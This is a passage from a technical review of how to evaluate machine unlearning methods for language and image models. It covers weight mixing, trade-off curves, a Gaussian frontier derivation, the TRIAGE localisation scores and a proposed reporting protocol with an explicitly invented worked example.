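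The ranking changes with the model and the number of authors to forget. With 20 authors, GradDiff came first on Llama with 0.098, well ahead of gradient ascent with a KL penalty at 0.279. On Phi-1.5, plain gradient ascent had the best removal score for both 10 and 20 authors. But with 10 authors, it scored 0.235 on reworded versions of the forgotten questions, compared with 0.237 for the original model, so it had suppressed little more than the exact wording.

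### Is mixing neutral between methods?

The comparison is fair only if mixing brings every method to the same retention and reduces each method's removal by about the same amount. The published figures give reason to doubt both conditions.

Retention is only roughly equal across the 18 models scored on the original wording, ranging from 85% to 95% of its original value. The floor for Llama is 90% of 0.828, or 0.745, and 7 of the 18 models fall below it. The published search returns the last α it tried, even if the model failed at that α, which may explain why some models are below the floor.

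The ranking also depends on τ. It changes with τ in Wang, Han and colleagues' figures for Llama, although they state that it stays the same. The table gives the extraction strength of forgotten answers for three values of τ, again with 10 authors to forget. Preference optimisation trains the model to reply "I don't know".

| Method | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
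| GradDiff | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.330 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.701 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.189 | 0.281 | 0.116 |
| RMU | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.400 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.549 |

Gradient ascent falls from third to last as τ rises, and NPO climbs from fourth to second. Only first place is stable.

NPO's row is also strange because its score is lower at τ = 0.9 than at τ = 0.4, when requiring more retention should leave more of the forgotten answers in place. Either the runs used different settings, or the scores don't change steadily with α, which the search relies on them doing.

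NPO does poorly at low τ partly because mixing can weaken an unlearning method but can't strengthen it. At τ = 0.4, NPO still had a retained score of 0.54, while the other methods' scores had fallen to between 0.31 and 0.35. The comparison therefore penalised NPO for removing less without crediting it for keeping more.

Two methods with equal scores before mixing can have different scores after it. Suppose a model's output on a forgotten question is a·b, with both weights equal to 1. One method sets a to 0 and another sets both weights to 0, and each lowers a retained output from 1 to 0.8, so their scores are identical. If the retained output must be at least 0.9, both methods are mixed with the original model at α = 0.5. The forgotten output then returns to 0.5 for the first method but only 0.25 for the second. The difference comes from the path between the original and edited weights, since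 the edited models themselves score the same.

The path matters even more because networks have symmetries. In the eight-weight network used earlier to test weight distances, exchanging the two hidden units changes no output. But averaging the weights of the original and exchanged networks produces a network that outputs zero on every input, because the outgoing weights cancel. Mixing weights would therefore be meaningless for a network distilled into new random weights, and unreliable after an unlearning method that rescales units. It makes most sense for methods that fine-tune the same starting model in small steps.

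Retuning each method until it reaches the required retention avoids these problems. Wang, Han and colleagues argue that this takes a lot of computation and that results are too sensitive to the settings. Their GradDiff results support the second point. With the weight on the retain loss set to 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10, the forgotten score after mixing was 0.436, 0.339, 0.090, 0.209 and 0.453 respectively, for 10 authors on Llama.

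The same figures also make the ranking less reliable, though. The main comparison uses a weight of 2 for GradDiff throughout, but at a weight of 4, GradDiff would have beaten every other method in the 10-author comparison while staying above the retention floor. The paper gives only one figure per setting and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues object more generally that mixing restores retention by giving up some of the removal. This matters less for comparing methods than for a model someone intends to use. But it means unlearning with control ranks mixtures rather than the models the methods produced, and each mixture's L2 distance from the original is only α times that of the corresponding unmixed model.

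### Trade-off curves

Comparing methods at one matched level of retention can miss differences at other levels. A fuller comparison runs each method at many strengths and plots removal against retention. If one method removes more at every level of retention, it is better on those two measures. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much retention the user needs.

Khalafi and colleagues compare their constrained methods with weighted sums in this way, with one point for each constraint threshold or penalty weight. In one experiment, an image generator trained on photographs of faces had to stop reproducing three of them. The weighted method gave all three the same weight, while the constrained method raised the weight on photographs that were hard to remove and lowered it on the others. The constrained method changed the generator's other images less than the weighted method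 did when both produced images equally similar to the most closely copied photograph.

Scoring by the most closely copied photograph also stops an average from hiding one that came back.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and tried to keep the concept "cowboy" while removing the horses that tend to appear with it. At the same likelihood of a horse, the version with a likelihood constraint stayed closer to the original cowboy images than an existing concept-erasure method did. This was true on both KL and Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares features of two sets of images. The KID result is more convincing because the method minimises KL directly.

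The KL constraint disturbs retained content more than the likelihood constraint does, even when both remove the same amount of unwanted content, and a small example shows why. In this example, a generator produces three kinds of image with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the unwanted concept produces the same kinds with probabilities of 0.1%, 4.9% and 95%. Khalafi and colleagues derive the best model for each constraint. The best model under the KL constraint divides a power of each original probability by a power of the corresponding unwanted one. The best model under the likelihood constraint multiplies each original probability by e^(−λu), where u is the corresponding unwanted probability. Both models in the table are tuned to produce the third kind 1.6% of the time.

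| Model | First kind | Second kind | Third kind | KL(changed‖original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| KL constraint | 83% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.41 |
| Likelihood constraint | 53% | 46% | 1.6% | 0.16 |

The first two kinds are both rare under the unwanted concept, but dividing by 0.1% has a much larger effect than dividing by 4.9%.

These formulas assume that the generator can produce any distribution. Khalafi and colleagues expect a real network to fall further short of this ideal when the constraint is strict or when the wanted and unwanted concepts overlap. A measured curve therefore depends on the network and training budget as well as the method, and a better curve may exist.

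### The frontier for two Gaussian distributions

Allouah and colleagues work out a case in which the best possible curve has an exact formula. They want a data distribution p that is far from the distribution to forget and close to the one to keep:

KL(forget‖p) ≥ α and KL(keep‖p) ≤ ε.

Here α and ε are thresholds, and α has nothing to do with the mixing share above. A pair (α, ε) lies on the frontier if no choice of p improves one threshold without worsening the other. For bell curves with the same spread, the frontier is

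ε = (√α − √K)² for α ≥ K, where K = KL(forget‖keep).

The formula follows from the rule used earlier for the house model, that KL is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. If the forget mean is 0, the keep mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, then K = 2.

| Mean of p | KL(forget‖p) | KL(keep‖p) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
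| 2 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | yes |

Moving the mean from 1 to 2 improves both removal and retention. Moving it past 2 improves removal further but worsens retention. Retraining fits only the retained data, which gives a mean of 2, so every point on the frontier beyond 2 overshoots the retrained model. In this example, matching a retrained model involves no trade-off between removal and retention.

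Here the quantity to minimise is the number of examples deleted. The method deletes examples from the forget distribution and refits, which moves p from somewhere between the two means towards the keep mean. Deleting the examples furthest from the keep mean first requires fewer deletions than deleting at random. In a simulation with two similar distributions, it took 18% of the forget examples instead of 65% to achieve half the removal of full deletion. On CIFAR-10, it took 50% of the cat photographs instead of 80% to halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, and accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at around 82%.

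"Minimal" refers to the dataset here, and retraining can still change every weight. The retrained model's extra loss on forgotten data is guaranteed only to be at least α minus the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If the two groups contain different questions but the same rule determines the right answers, that lower bound can be zero.

### Separating damage near the target from general damage

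A single retention score combines losses that differ in importance. In the first WMDP experiment, the MMLU average hid the drop in virology. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) therefore evaluates unlearning on three sets of text: the forget set, neighbouring material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text.

Their main measure, CoFi, tracks how much the loss's sensitivity to each weight changes on each set. A weight's sensitivity is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the text. The score is the L2 norm of the change in these averages, divided by the L2 norm of the original averages. If two weights start with averages of 4 and 1 and end with 1 and 1, the score is 3/√17, or about 73%.

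TRIAGE sorts models into four classes by these scores:

- no-op, if every score is below 1.5%;
- globally destructive, if the score on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two;
- partially localised, if the forget set changed more than the neighbouring material;
- collateral dominant, if the neighbouring material changed at least as much.

The table gives results for some of the 12 methods tested on hazardous biology and cybersecurity with Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy columns use MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security as the neighbouring material, and each drop is a percentage of the original accuracy. DPO is the preference-training method that NPO is based on.

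| Method | CoFi, forget | CoFi, neighbouring | CoFi, general | Accuracy drop, forget | Accuracy drop, neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

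Gradient ascent differs very clearly from the other methods on general text. Its accuracy fell to about chance on both the forget questions and the neighbouring ones, so it would have looked like the best method here on the forget score alone.

CoFi and accuracy give conflicting results about damage near the target. For NPO and DPO, the internal change was larger on neighbouring material, but the accuracy drop was larger on the forget set. Over all 12 methods, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.13. Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that CoFi is right in these cases. It may detect harm that doesn't show up in the answers to the questions, or internal changes with no practical effect.

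Some of the differences between classes are also too small for the measurements to establish. RMU is the only method classed as partially localised in this experiment, and Adaptive-RMU is classed as collateral dominant, but each method's 95% confidence intervals for the forget and neighbouring scores overlap. RMU's class also changes with the model, as it was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr.

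CoFi also has the rescaling problem. Making a weight ten times as large and compensating elsewhere divides its squared gradient by 100 without changing any output. This matters little for the methods in the table, which fine-tune the weights without rescaling units, but it rules out comparisons with a model whose units have a different scale.

The three-way split makes relearning results easier to interpret. After the same further training, RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget questions and Adaptive-RMU regained 30, while the globally destructive models in the test regained at most 1.2. Scores on general text show that these destructive models had collapsed, so their low recovery should not be taken as durable forgetting.

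A near-zero CoFi score is harder to interpret. Most methods scored near zero on TOFU, where removing one batch of fine-tuned biographies may need only a small internal change. On hazardous biology, a near-zero score and unchanged accuracy mean the method did almost nothing.

### A protocol for reporting

These studies suggest the following procedure for comparing methods.

1. Name the reference model and fix the removal constraint before running any method. Test reworded questions, and report the least forgotten item as well as the average.
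2. Run each method at several strengths and plot removal against retention. Retune the methods where possible. If the budget allows only weight mixing, report the retention that each mixture reached.
3. Compare the models at a matched level of retention, and state how close the match is.
4. At that level, report a weight distance, an activation distance and retain KL for every method, including the measures it doesn't optimise.
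5. Report neighbouring and general material separately.
6. Give every model the same further training, along with a control model that never saw the forget set.
7. Repeat the runs, and treat a difference as real only if it exceeds the spread between them.

The two methods below and all their figures are invented. The original model correctly answers 70% of the questions in the forget set and 60% of the retained questions, and guessing would score 25%. Method A adjusts every weight slightly, while Method B deletes a small share of the weights. Repeated runs differ by up to 2 points.

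With each method at its developers' preferred strength, A scores 28% on the forget set and 50% on retained questions, while B scores 34% and 57%. A removes more of the target knowledge but also does more damage to the rest, so these scores don't show which method is better. Running both at several strengths gives the following accuracy on the forget set.

| Retained accuracy | Method A | Method B |
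|---|---|---|
| 59% | 45% | 52% |
| 57% | 34% | 34% |
| 54% | 31% | 27% |

The curves cross at 57%, where the two models match on both removal and retention, so the remaining measures can be compared directly. A is better if retained accuracy can fall by only one point, and B is better if it can fall by six.

| Measure at 57% retained accuracy | Method A | Method B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
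| L2 weight change, relative to the original weights | 1% | 18% | A |
| Share of weights changed | 100% | 2% | B |
| Average activation change on retained text | 2% | 5% | A |
| Retain KL on general text | 0.03 | 0.05 | A |
| Accuracy lost on neighbouring subjects | 9 points | 4 points | B |
| Forget-set accuracy after relearning | 63% | 44% | B |

The control model scores 40% after the same relearning. At this level of retention, B does less damage to neighbouring subjects and its forgetting is more durable, since both gaps exceed the spread between runs. A changed the model less as measured by weight distance, activations and retain KL, but B changed fewer weights, so which method made the smaller change depends on the measure.

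The comparison changes if the removal constraint includes relearning. Suppose a model must score no more than 45% on the forget set after relearning. B already passes, but A passes only at a much greater strength, where its retained accuracy is 46%, its retain KL is 0.40 and its relative weight change is 6%. B's retained accuracy is then 11 points higher than A's, and its retain KL is lower. A still has the smaller weight distance, so it would rank first in a paper that reported only that distance.
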